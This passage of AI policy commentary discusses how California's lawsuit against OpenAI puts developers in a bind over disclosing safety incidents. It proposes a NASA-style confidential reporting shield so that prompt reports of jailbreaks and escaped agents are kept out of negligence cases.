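California's suit gives developers reason to fear both disclosing incidents and withholding details about them. OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents and its alleged refusal to provide the details are now both evidence against it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public records requests, but neither text stops a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in court.

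An AI law could adapt a compromise from aviation. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. The AI law could keep prompt reports of jailbreaks and escaped agents out of negligence cases if nobody had been hurt when the developer filed them. Anyone harmed later could still use the developer's other records, including those showing what it did after filing.
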